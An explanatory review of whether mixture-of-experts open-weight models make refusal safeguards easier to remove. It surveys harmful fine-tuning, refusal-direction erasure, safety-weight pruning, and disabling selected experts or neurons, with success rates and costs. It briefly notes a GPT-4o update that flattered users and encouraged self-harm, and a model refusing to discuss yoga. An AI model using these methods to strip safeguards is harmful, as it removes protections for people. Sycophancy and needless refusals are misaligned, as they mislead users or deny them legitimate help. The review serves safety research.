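# Does architectural modularity make safeguards easier to strip from open-weight models?

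## Open weights, refusals and mixture-of-experts models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Developers of open-weight large language models include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France, and OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon in the United States, among others. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help breaking into a company's network. These refusals are one kind of safeguard. A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, whether the developer trains it into the weights or adds it outside them.

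Many of the largest open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design. In the older, dense design, a model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word). An MoE model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, which saves a great deal of computation. The design also divides the model into parts with known boundaries, and some researchers report that refusals depend heavily on a small number of those parts. If they are right, someone who has the weights might be able to remove refusals by switching off, replacing or bypassing the relevant experts, with less effort than it takes to remove them from a dense model.

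### What a download hands over

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers. Users send requests through an account, so the company can log and filter the traffic, check who its customers are and ban those who break its rules. These controls all depend on requests reaching the company. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine or a rented one, so the developer has no traffic to monitor or account to close.

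*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone who holds a model's weights can skip the filters that came with them, fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples, and pass on copies that nobody can recall. The paper compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the models, acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the refusals away and that the company could not add new protections or revoke access after release.

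Users of closed models can also attack refusals, but mostly with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around them. Someone with the weights can tamper, which means changing a model's weights or internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in a way that weakens its safeguards. The access that permits tampering is also why people want open weights. Amazon (2026), announcing its Ergo model, explained that customers wanted the control to host a model themselves or adapt it with data they already hold. Safety researchers outside the big companies depend on the same access, and nothing in the weights file distinguishes these uses from tampering.

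### How refusals get into the weights

Developers train language models in two broad stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text and picks up most of its knowledge, including chemistry and programming. During post-training, the developer uses a much smaller body of examples and graded answers to teach the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and decline certain requests. For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

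Refusal training usually leaves a model's underlying knowledge intact. It rewards a different response to certain requests, and a model can learn to recognize and decline those requests without losing the knowledge needed to answer them. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is also hard to erase or substantially modify once a model has absorbed it. Some developers therefore filter dangerous material out before pretraining, as OpenAI did with hazardous biosecurity text. If a model has learned the material, a person who strips out the refusals recovers an ability that was there all along. In dense models, the refusals can depend on a single "refusal direction" in the activations, along which refused requests differ from harmless ones.

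Researchers measure safeguard removal with two numbers. The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that get a response which a judge, human or automated, rates as harmful. The two need not add up to 100%, because some responses are neither refusals nor harmful. For example, if an altered model receives 100 harmful requests, declines 10, gives harmful answers to 60 and produces rambling or useless text for the other 30, its refusal rate is 10% and its ASR is 60%. An edit that badly damages a model's command of language can push the refusal rate to zero while leaving the ASR low, so a fall in refusals means little without the ASR and the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, which measure its general ability.

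Unaltered models refuse at very different rates. Mistral measured refusals on the cyber-related prompts in three public test sets and reported 97% for its own Mistral Large 4, 94% for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 87% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, 84% for Google's Gemma-4-31B and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These figures come from a vendor whose own model ranked first. They also cover only the models as released, and a high refusal rate at release is no evidence that the refusals are hard to remove.

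### From the dense layer to the MoE layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token is represented as a vector, a list of numbers (2,880 of them in the gpt-oss models). In each layer, attention first mixes in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. In its simplest form, the feed-forward network multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a function that suppresses some entries and lets others through, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The layer adds the result back to the token's vector and passes it to the next layer. In a dense model, all tokens go through the same feed-forward matrices in a given layer.

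An MoE layer keeps the attention part and swaps the single feed-forward network for a set of them. As *OTCE* (2024), a paper on a hybrid model design, describes the arrangement, each expert is an independent network, and a small component called the router, which learns together with the rest of the model, determines which tokens go to which experts. For each token the layer carries out four steps:

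1. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of its own, which yields one score per expert.
2. The layer keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores and skips the others.
3. A function called softmax turns the *k* scores into positive weights that add up to one.
4. Each chosen expert processes the vector, and the layer sums their outputs in proportion to the weights.

In symbols, the output is

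$$y=\sum_{i\in T} w_i\,E_i(x),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in T}e^{s_j}}$$

where $x$ is the token's vector, $s_i$ is the router's score for expert $i$, $T$ is the set of the top $k$ experts, $E_i(x)$ is what expert $i$ computes and $w_i$ is its routing weight.

A toy layer makes this concrete. It has four experts, two of which run for each token, and the vectors have only two entries.

| Expert | Router score | Routing weight | Expert output |
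|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | none | not computed |
| B | 2.0 | 0.73 | (1, 3) |
| C | −1.0 | none | not computed |
| D | 1.0 | 0.27 | (4, −1) |

B and D have the highest scores, so the layer runs them and skips A and C. Since $e^{2}\approx 7.39$ and $e^{1}\approx 2.72$, B's weight is 7.39 / 10.11 ≈ 0.73 and D's is 0.27. The layer's output is 0.73 × (1, 3) + 0.27 × (4, −1), or about (1.81, 1.92).

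Now suppose that B is unavailable. A has the next-highest score and replaces it, so the weights become 0.62 for D and 0.38 for A. If A's output for this token is (0, 2), the layer produces about (2.49, 0.13). The parameters in A, C and D haven't changed, but every later layer receives a different vector, and the routers in those layers may score their own experts differently as a result. Losing one expert could therefore have a large effect on a behaviour and also damage unrelated behaviours.

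The formula above follows the gpt-oss models, which apply softmax only to the chosen experts' scores. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes applying softmax to all the experts' scores before choosing among them. In the toy layer, that would give B a weight of 0.61 and D a weight of 0.22, and the rest would go to experts that don't run.

Real layers are much bigger. The smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, has 24 layers of 32 experts and uses 4 per token in each layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts and uses 8, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). Each token therefore passes through 384 of the model's 6,144 experts, and a single layer allows about 1.4 trillion different sets of eight. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns the experts subjects. The router makes a new selection for every token at every layer,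 so a request of thirty tokens has thirty separate routes through the model, and there need not be any expert for chemistry, let alone for refusing.

### Shared experts and active parameters

The experts described so far are routed experts, but some MoE layers also include shared experts, which process every token whatever the router's scores. DeepSeek's researchers introduced shared experts of this kind in a design called DeepSeekMoE. *OTCE* explains that they were meant to hold common knowledge that each routed expert would otherwise have to duplicate. The MoE model in the *Qwen2 Technical Report* has 64 routed experts per layer, 8 of them active for a token, plus 8 shared experts. The gpt-oss models select all their experts through the router, and ApX, a site that lists model specifications, describes Qwen3-30B-A3B as having no shared experts either. A shared expert behaves like a small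 dense layer inside the MoE layer, so a change in routing cannot steer a token around it. Refusals implemented in shared experts would therefore be no easier to bypass by rerouting than refusals in a dense model.

The same goes for the parts of an MoE model outside the experts, whose size can be seen from parameter counts. Total parameters are all those stored in the file, while active parameters are those used for one token. OpenAI lists 20.9 billion total parameters for gpt-oss-20b: 19.1 billion in the MoE blocks, 0.6 billion in attention and about 1.2 billion in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Each token uses an eighth of the experts (about 2.4 billion parameters), all of the attention, and the half of the tables that converts vectors back into tokens. That makes 3.6 billion active parameters, or 17% of the total. A third of the active parameters are therefore the same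 for every token, and a refusal could depend on them as easily as on the experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B is sparser, with 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters active.

The memory a model needs depends largely on its total parameters, and the arithmetic it does per token depends largely on its active parameters. Mixture-of-experts models are popular mostly because they have many total parameters but use few for each token, so developers can build a model that stores a lot of knowledge and is cheap to run.

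### How common the design has become

In August 2025, *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025), a study of that model's speed and energy use, already described MoE as having reshaped the open-weight field. The late-2026 releases support this. DeepSeek (2026) presents its V4.1-Flash as an MoE model that activates fewer parameters when it reads input than when it writes output. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in late October, and Franzen (2026) reports its size as 1 trillion parameters in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Amazon released Ergo on December 1. EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026) gives its parameter counts, and TrustList's *Ergo launch* reports that it has 256 routed experts, with 8 active per token, plus one shared expert. Sebastian Raschka's *nemotron 3 ultra latent moe* describes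 Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as an MoE model too.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 8 billion (input), 16 billion (output) | 1.4% and 2.9% | DeepSeek |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% | OpenAI |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% | Franzen |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.0% | EconoTimes |
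| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10% | Sebastian Raschka |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 11% | *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 17% | OpenAI |

Two other prominent models are very probably also MoE models, though the evidence is indirect. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the model at 2.8 trillion parameters. A dense model of that size would do about fifty times as much arithmetic per token as Ergo, yet in Amazon's own software tests Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $1.58 a task and Ergo cost $1.41. Such similar prices are hard to explain if Kimi K3.1 Pro is dense, and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 was an MoE model. The second model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, comes from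 a line that had adopted the MoE design by 2025, with GLM-4.5.

Dense open-weight models still exist at smaller sizes. *Primers • Qwen3* lists six dense models in the original Qwen3 family, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and two MoE models, the larger with 235 billion.

### Degrees of modularity

Safeguards vary in how separate they are from the model they protect. The most separate kind is a filter, a second program that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. It is often a small model itself, with its own weights in its own file. Anyone who runs the main model alone removes the filter completely, without reducing the main model's abilities.

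An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a model whose own weights stay fixed. A common form adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing matrix. For a square matrix 2,880 entries wide, two thin matrices of width 16 hold about 92,000 numbers, compared with 8.3 million in the original. If a developer taught refusals through an adapter alone and shipped it as a separate file, detaching it would restore the earlier model exactly.

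Experts inside an MoE model are separate in a weaker sense. Each expert's matrices are stored at a known place in the file, so anyone can alter expert 17 of layer 9 and nothing else. But the experts, router and attention weights were trained together and adapted to one another, and removing one does not restore an earlier working model. The feed-forward network in a dense model is not divided into experts, so anyone looking for the part that matters for refusals has to find it by measurement.

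An MoE architecture divides weights into separate blocks, but this doesn't guarantee that behaviours are divided the same way. Refusals might depend on a handful of experts, be spread thinly over thousands, or depend mainly on attention and shared experts, and the parameter table would look the same in each case. A dense network has no such blocks but can still represent a behaviour compactly, as the refusal direction suggests. So an MoE architecture might make refusals easier to remove, or it might only make the blocks of weights easier to identify.

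### What "cheaper" means

Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that protection can at best make this onerous. On that view, the useful question about a safeguard is how hard it is to remove from weights someone already has. This difficulty is called tamper resistance.

The first requirement is a set of examples. Harmful fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of compliance with harmful requests, which somebody has to write or find. Methods that edit weights directly may not need such answers, but they often need a collection of prompts to locate what to edit, and a fair count of examples includes those prompts.

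The second is computation, which the MoE design makes harder in one way and easier in another. All the experts normally have to be in memory, even though few of them run. According to TrustList, Ergo's files take up between 626 gigabytes and 2.2 terabytes, depending on numerical precision. That is too large for ordinary hardware, but gpt-oss-20b runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory. Arithmetic per token is low, however. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* gives the roughly 3 billion active parameters of its two test models as a reason fine-tuning them was feasible on standard graphics processors.

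Stripping safeguards also takes skill and time. Finding the right experts within a model may require an understanding of its internals, while fine-tuning takes more routine knowledge. Only the first person has to do all this work, because others can download the modified model. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards already exist. Anyone who downloads one needs no more skill than it takes to run any other model.

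The last measure of an attack is how much general ability the model loses. Removing refusals does serious damage if the model can no longer write working code, even if the edit took a minute. These measures trade off against one another, so a method can do better on one and worse on the rest. A claim that MoE models are easier to strip therefore has to specify which measure improved and which dense model is the comparison. Qwen3-30B-A3B and the dense Qwen3-32B come from the same family and are nearly the same size on disk at equal precision, but the dense model uses about ten times as many parameters per token. Compared with the dense Qwen3-4B, the MoE model uses a similar number of parameters per token but has more than seven times as many in total. An attack on the MoE model could look easy compared with an attack on one of these dense models and ordinary compared with an attack on the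 other.

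## Removing separate filters and the refusals of dense models

Separate filters and the refusals of dense models are older safeguards that provide a baseline for judging MoE models. Filters are the most modular kind of safeguard, while a dense model's refusals share their weights with everything else the model does. Even so, researchers have been removing those refusals with few resources since 2023, which limits how much an MoE design could reduce the resources needed.

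### Filters that run beside the model

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022 with a safety filter but did not explain how the filter worked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked it out from the public code. After the model generated a complete image, a separate OpenAI model, CLIP, converted the image into a vector. The filter then measured how close that vector was to 17 stored vectors, each representing an unwanted concept. If any similarity passed a preset threshold, the user received a black image. All 17 concepts were sexual, so the filter did not block violence or gore.

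The filter checked each picture after the image model had finished it, so anyone running the code on their own computer could skip the check. The developers had announced a controlled release to researchers without the filter, then added it three days before the public launch. Rando and colleagues thought that removing sensitive images from the training data would probably prevent misuse much better than any output filter.

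For language models, the equivalent is a guard model, a second language model that labels requests and responses as safe or unsafe. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, notes that deployed systems often include one, such as Meta's Llama Guard. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the refusals of a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge its answers to harmful requests. The guard rated at least 93% of them as unsafe. Llama Guard 3 is a separate model with 8 billion parameters, which the attack didn't change, so a company hosting the altered chat model could still use the guard to block most of those answers.

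Changing hosts was enough to remove the filter from Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the model on Moonshot's own service, with the provider's filter active, and also ran the official weights on another company's servers, with no such filter. The two set-ups also differed in whether the model reasoned before answering, so comparing them doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

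### A handful of harmful examples

Dense models don't store their refusals in a separate file that can be deleted. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how much further training it takes to undo the refusals of Llama-2-7b-Chat, a dense open-weight model from Meta. They trained the model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, allowing all its weights to change, and then gave it 330 new harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of responses with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 50% after training on ten examples and to 80% after training on a hundred. Qi and colleagues contrast these small training sets with the thousands or millions of examples used in safety training.

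The attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. Fine-tuning it on ten examples raised the ASR from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Even harmless data weakened refusals somewhat. Llama-2-7b-Chat had an ASR of 16% after training on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers.

The finding has held up on models newer than Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Lee and colleagues repeated the attack on six dense models released in 2024, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, training only a small adapter for each. Training on 100 harmful examples cut refusal rates from 91–100% to 6% or less, and Llama Guard 3 rated 84–98% of the responses unsafe. Larger dense models cost more to fine-tune, but still little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a policy paper, cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who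 undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computation.

### One refusal direction or several

Harmful fine-tuning requires harmful answers to train on. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) presents a way to remove refusals without such answers.

To illustrate their idea, suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, which average (6, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The averages differ only in the first number, so the refusal direction runs along the first axis. Setting the first number to zero for every request erases this difference and preserves any information in the second number. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the refusal direction usually doesn't line up with a single axis, but the principle is the same.

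Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in all 13 dense chat models they tested, which came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. When they erased it, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply. When they added it to the activations for harmless requests, the models refused those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

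They also made the change permanent by editing weight matrices throughout the model, altering each only along the one direction. They then measured the ASR of six of the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set.

| Model | ASR before the edit | After, with default system prompt | After, with no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
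| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. Llama 2's includes explicit safety guidelines, and the edited Llama 2 models still gave few harmful answers with it in place. Someone running their own copy can delete the system prompt, so the last column is the relevant one for open weights.

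The edit barely changed general ability. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Accuracy did drop consistently on TruthfulQA, whose questions about conspiracies and stereotypes come close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. Arditi and colleagues estimated that altering a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computation. They warned that the result might not carry over to larger or later models, and that they did not know whether the direction represents refusal itself or something else, such as "danger".

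Later research has found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports "cones" of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every model it covers, all from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Any direction inside a cone controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of non-compliance, from declining to help with a crime to asking for missing details, and found that they had distinct directions. Erasing the safety direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities.

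Recognizing harm also appears to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes research by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A model could still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak had suppressed its refusal. Lee and colleagues found that a simple classifier built on a model's activations before harmful fine-tuning could still rank harmful requests above harmless ones afterward. It worked nearly as well on models that had never had safety training. This suggests that models learn the distinction in pretraining and that safety training links refusal to it, which would help explain why refusal is so easy to remove.

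None of this makes refusals harder to remove, because an attacker needs only one direction that works and a cone contains infinitely many. The approach also extends beyond dense models. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found usable refusal directions in three MoE models.

The edit takes little computation, but it can damage the model if done without care. Young compared four implementations on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found that the effect on GSM8K scores ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the implementation and the model. Two of the four lost less than 0.3 points on average, though this average covers only the three models for which Young had the necessary scores.

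### Safety-critical weights without experts

Erasing a direction changes matrices all over a model, so it doesn't show whether refusals depend on particular weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for such weights in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat models. They first deleted the weights that mattered most for refusals, but this also reduced the smaller model's average accuracy on six standard tests from 58% to about 35%, roughly the score expected from guessing.

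They then deleted only the safety-critical weights that ordinary tasks did not also rely on, less than 3% of the total. Afterward, the model refused almost no harmful requests, and its average accuracy stayed above 50%. Wei and colleagues describe this loss of ability as mild, but a model that fell to 50% would have lost about two fifths of its margin over guessing. A related edit, which changed at most 2.5% of the independent components, or ranks, of each weight matrix, preserved more accuracy (58%), and the model failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests. Wei and colleagues counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so these figures measure lost refusals and may overstate how much harmful help the models gave.

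The weights that mattered for refusals and those that mattered for ordinary tasks overlapped less in the feed-forward networks than in attention. MoE models divide their feed-forward networks into experts, so there is some reason to expect that refusals depend on certain experts more than on others.

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the idea of a fixed set of safety weights. Li and colleagues ran four published methods for locating such weights, including those of Wei and colleagues, on ten different collections of harmful requests. If a model had a single safety region, every collection should have led to it. To measure agreement, they divided the number of weights that appeared in all ten results by the number that appeared in at least one, so perfect agreement would give 1. Most values fell between 0.28 and 0.72,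 and they dropped further when Li and colleagues excluded weights that ordinary tasks used. One method, which looks for whole safety layers, did not yield the published regions.

This measure is strict, because a weight that appears in nine of the ten regions counts as a disagreement. It also doesn't test whether deleting any one of the regions would remove refusals. The results therefore undermine the claim that a particular 3% of the weights holds a model's refusals, but deleting any one of several different 3% sets might still remove them.

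This matters more to defenders than to attackers, because a defender has to block every way of removing refusals, while an attacker needs only one. Wei and colleagues tried to protect the most safety-relevant weights in Llama-2-7B-chat by freezing them during fine-tuning. Even with 67% of all weights frozen, the model answered 89% of harmful requests after training on 100 ordinary examples, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. Lee and colleagues froze whole layers instead. They found the depth at which restoring the original activations brought refusals back, froze every layer up to that depth (18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B) and repeated the attack. With 100 harmful examples, refusal rates still fell to 4% or less on all six models, because fine-tuning removed them by changing the layers above. Freezing did make some answers less harmful, and on Llama-3.1-8B it preserved refusals against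 ten or fewer harmful examples, which could help a company whose training data contains a few by accident.

### How much could modularity save?

Researchers have found small targets for removing refusals in dense models, which have no separate experts, and removal has been cheap. If erasing a direction from a 70-billion-parameter dense model costs less than $5 in computation, a method that exploited experts would save less than $5 on a model that costs about as much to process. Compared with fine-tuning at $200, it would save at most $200. Modularity might therefore make removal many times cheaper while hardly changing what an attacker has to spend.

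A slightly simpler method could still matter to people with little skill, who may also have the most to gain from an altered model. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines a model's "uplift" as the margin between what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources and what the model provides, and that margin may be large for a novice. But a novice can usually download a copy that someone else has already altered. If a model is so new or obscure that nobody has altered it yet, a simpler method would let more people make the first altered copy, which might then appear sooner.

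For very large models, hardware becomes the main expense. Forkast, a news site, reported that Kimi K3 put offensive cyber abilities within reach of anyone with the computing resources to host its 2.8 trillion parameters. Another Forkast report said the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes. Fine-tuning a model normally takes more memory than running it, so a method that altered a few experts without training could help someone who can afford only to run the model.

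The examples so far suggest that the benefit would be limited. *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-drafted newsletter and so a weak source, summarizes an independent evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A tester spent less than $500 and about ten hours fine-tuning the model, which cut its refusal rate from 100% to 5% and left its core capabilities intact. Anyone who can afford the machines to run a model of that size can probably afford another $500. Direction edits, which need no training, also work on large models. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), one such edit to a 320-billion-parameter MoE model cut refusal rates from at least 92% on six of seven test sets to between 8% and 48% on all seven. Many refusals remained, so a method aimed at experts might still be useful if it removed more of them or did less damage to general ability.

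All these prices come from models that offered little resistance to tampering. If developers found a way to make fine-tuning and direction edits expensive, modularity could save an attacker much more. The attacker could also get around these defenses by going through the experts, if the developers had overlooked that route.

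## Switching off experts and neurons

An attacker can remove safeguards by targeting particular experts only if refusals depend on those experts. Several research groups have tested this by disabling chosen experts while a model runs and counting how many requests it still refuses. An expert is safety-critical if removing it lowers refusals of harmful requests more than removing a comparable expert would. Most of the difficulty with the evidence is in deciding which experts are comparable.

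### Twelve experts out of 6,144

Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEX*, compared how four MoE models route harmful requests, jailbreak versions of those requests, and harmless requests. They used the differences to identify a few experts in each model that seemed to control refusal, and then disabled them.

| Model | Routed experts disabled | Share disabled | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Share of refusals left |
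|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 0.2% | 93.6% | 71.6% | 76% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat | 5 of 1,440 | 0.3% | 87.4% | 65.0% | 74% |
| deepseek-moe-16b-chat | 5 of 1,728 | 0.3% | 85.2% | 64.4% | 76% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 2 of 256 | 0.8% | 70.8% | 51.2% | 72% |

The refusal rate fell by 20 to 22 points in every model. If all experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B contributed equally and their effects added up, disabling 0.2% of them would remove about 0.2% of refusals. Disabling these twelve experts removed 24%, so they matter far more than their number suggests. But the model still declined seven in ten harmful requests, so it had not lost its safeguard. Rewording the requests as jailbreak prompts had a larger effect, lowering the unaltered model's refusal rate to 45.2%, a bigger drop than in the dense Qwen3-32B.

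Lai and colleagues measured only refusals in this experiment. They report no attack success rate (ASR) or benchmark scores for the altered models, so the models may have answered some of the prompts they stopped refusing with rambling instead of harmful help. They also did not disable an equal number of other experts for comparison.

### Why random experts are a weak control

Experts picked at random are an imperfect comparison because they usually process fewer tokens than the chosen ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of the 128 experts in a layer for each token, so an expert handles 6.25% of its layer's tokens on average. But Lai and colleagues found that some experts in this model run much more often than average, and they chose their twelve from among the experts that ran often on harmful requests.

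Suppose, for illustration, that each of the twelve experts handles 25% of the tokens in its layer. A token would then pass through three of them on average (12 × 0.25), compared with 0.75 of twelve average experts. Disabling the busy set would therefore disturb four times as much of the model's processing, even if none of those experts had anything to do with safety. Refusals might fall simply because the model was working less well. The right control is a set of experts that run equally often on the same prompts but were not singled out for safety.

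One result in *SAFEX* comes close to such a control, though Lai and colleagues ran it for another purpose. A simpler version of their selection method selected 15 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and disabling them lowered the refusal rate by only 7 points, to 86.6%. If these 15 were used about as often as the original 12, heavy use would account for perhaps a third of the 22-point drop, and the rest would reflect something more specific. Without usage figures for the two sets, this is a guess. The result does show that which experts are disabled matters more than how many, and that a slightly different selection method can remove most of the effect.

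Even a control matched for use could miss a few unusual experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three particular experts from the same Qwen3 model raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 8.70 to 59.86. The model also began to repeat itself and lost its ability to reason. Removing three other experts left perplexity at 8.71. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) identifies the same three "super experts" in this model and in a later version of it. They differ from other experts in the extreme size of their outputs, which an expert can produce without running especially often.

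That study also shows how to build a better control. Its researchers repeated a pruning run but spared the super experts, removing the same number of other experts and about the same share of the routing. Nobody has published a test of refusals that matches whole experts in this way. Without such a control, an experiment that disables experts and reports only refusals cannot distinguish a lost safeguard from a damaged model.

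### Ten experts in DeepSeek-R1, or a fifth of all experts

In *Mixture of Tunable Experts*, Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues (2025) disabled ten selected experts in DeepSeek-R1, or 0.07% of its 14,848 routed experts. The model then answered about 40% of the questions in their test set that it had previously refused, compared with about 9% when they disabled ten random experts as a control. On a separate set of 1,360 prompts about sensitive topics, disabling the selected ten led the model to answer 52% of the prompts it had previously refused. Forcing the same experts to run turned about 10% of one class of answers into refusals. The altered model did as well as before on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability.

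This is the strongest evidence that refusals can depend on a handful of experts, but the refusals were unusual. Dahlke and colleagues chose the experts using questions about what happened at a given time and place, and DeepSeek-R1 refused mainly when the place was in China. It refused with a stock sentence, skipping the reasoning it normally writes out first. A fixed reply to a narrow range of topics may well be easier to locate than refusals of requests about weapons, fraud and hacking. Dahlke and colleagues also did not match the random experts to the chosen ones by how often the model uses them.

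Making models comply with harmful requests by disabling whole experts has required disabling many more of these experts. *Large Language Lobotomy* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) raised the average ASR of eight MoE models from 7.3% to 70.4% by disabling an average of 19.5% of their routed experts. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen experts gave an average ASR of 16.9%. The share of experts disabled was 47.7% in Mixtral and 11.4% in a newer version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, where it amounted to about 700 experts, compared with the twelve in *SAFEX*.

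The 70.4% also overstates how well the method works, because it counts a request as a success if any attempt produced a harmful answer as more and more experts were disabled. When te Lintelo and colleagues disabled the same set of experts for every request, the success rate averaged 27.5% at the best of the three set sizes they tried. With the largest set, two models produced no harmful answers because their output had become incoherent. The altered models lost an average of 3.5 points on five language tests, and Mixtral lost 8.8.

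### Neurons inside the experts

An expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, each of which is one entry in the vector that the expert computes between its first and last matrices. In *GateBreaker*, Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) left the experts running and disabled only some of the neurons inside them. They tested eight MoE models from seven developers on more than 300 harmful requests, using two automated judges and a person who filtered out gibberish. The study is not independent of *Large Language Lobotomy*, because Wu and Picek worked on both.

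Disabling an average of 2.6% of the neurons in the targeted layers raised the average attack success rate across eight models from 7.4% to 64.9%. The rise was largest in gpt-oss-20b, from 1.6% to 80.2%. In a separate test, the rate for the larger gpt-oss-120b rose from 1.3% to 69.0%. For comparison, Wu and colleagues applied *SAFEX*, which removes whole experts, to the same eight models and got an average of 29.9%, with only 6.4% on gpt-oss-20b.

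The control is better here too. Wu and colleagues disabled equal numbers of random neurons, first from all experts and then from only the experts that contained their chosen neurons. The average ASRs were 7.8% and 11.8%, close to the 7.4% of the unaltered models. The second control largely accounts for heavy use of the chosen experts, because the random and chosen neurons sit in the same experts and receive the same tokens. The match is still imperfect, since the chosen neurons may have been more active than their neighbours. But the gap between 11.8% and the 64.9% from disabling the chosen neurons is hard to attribute to general disruption, and only weakening those neurons gave intermediate results.

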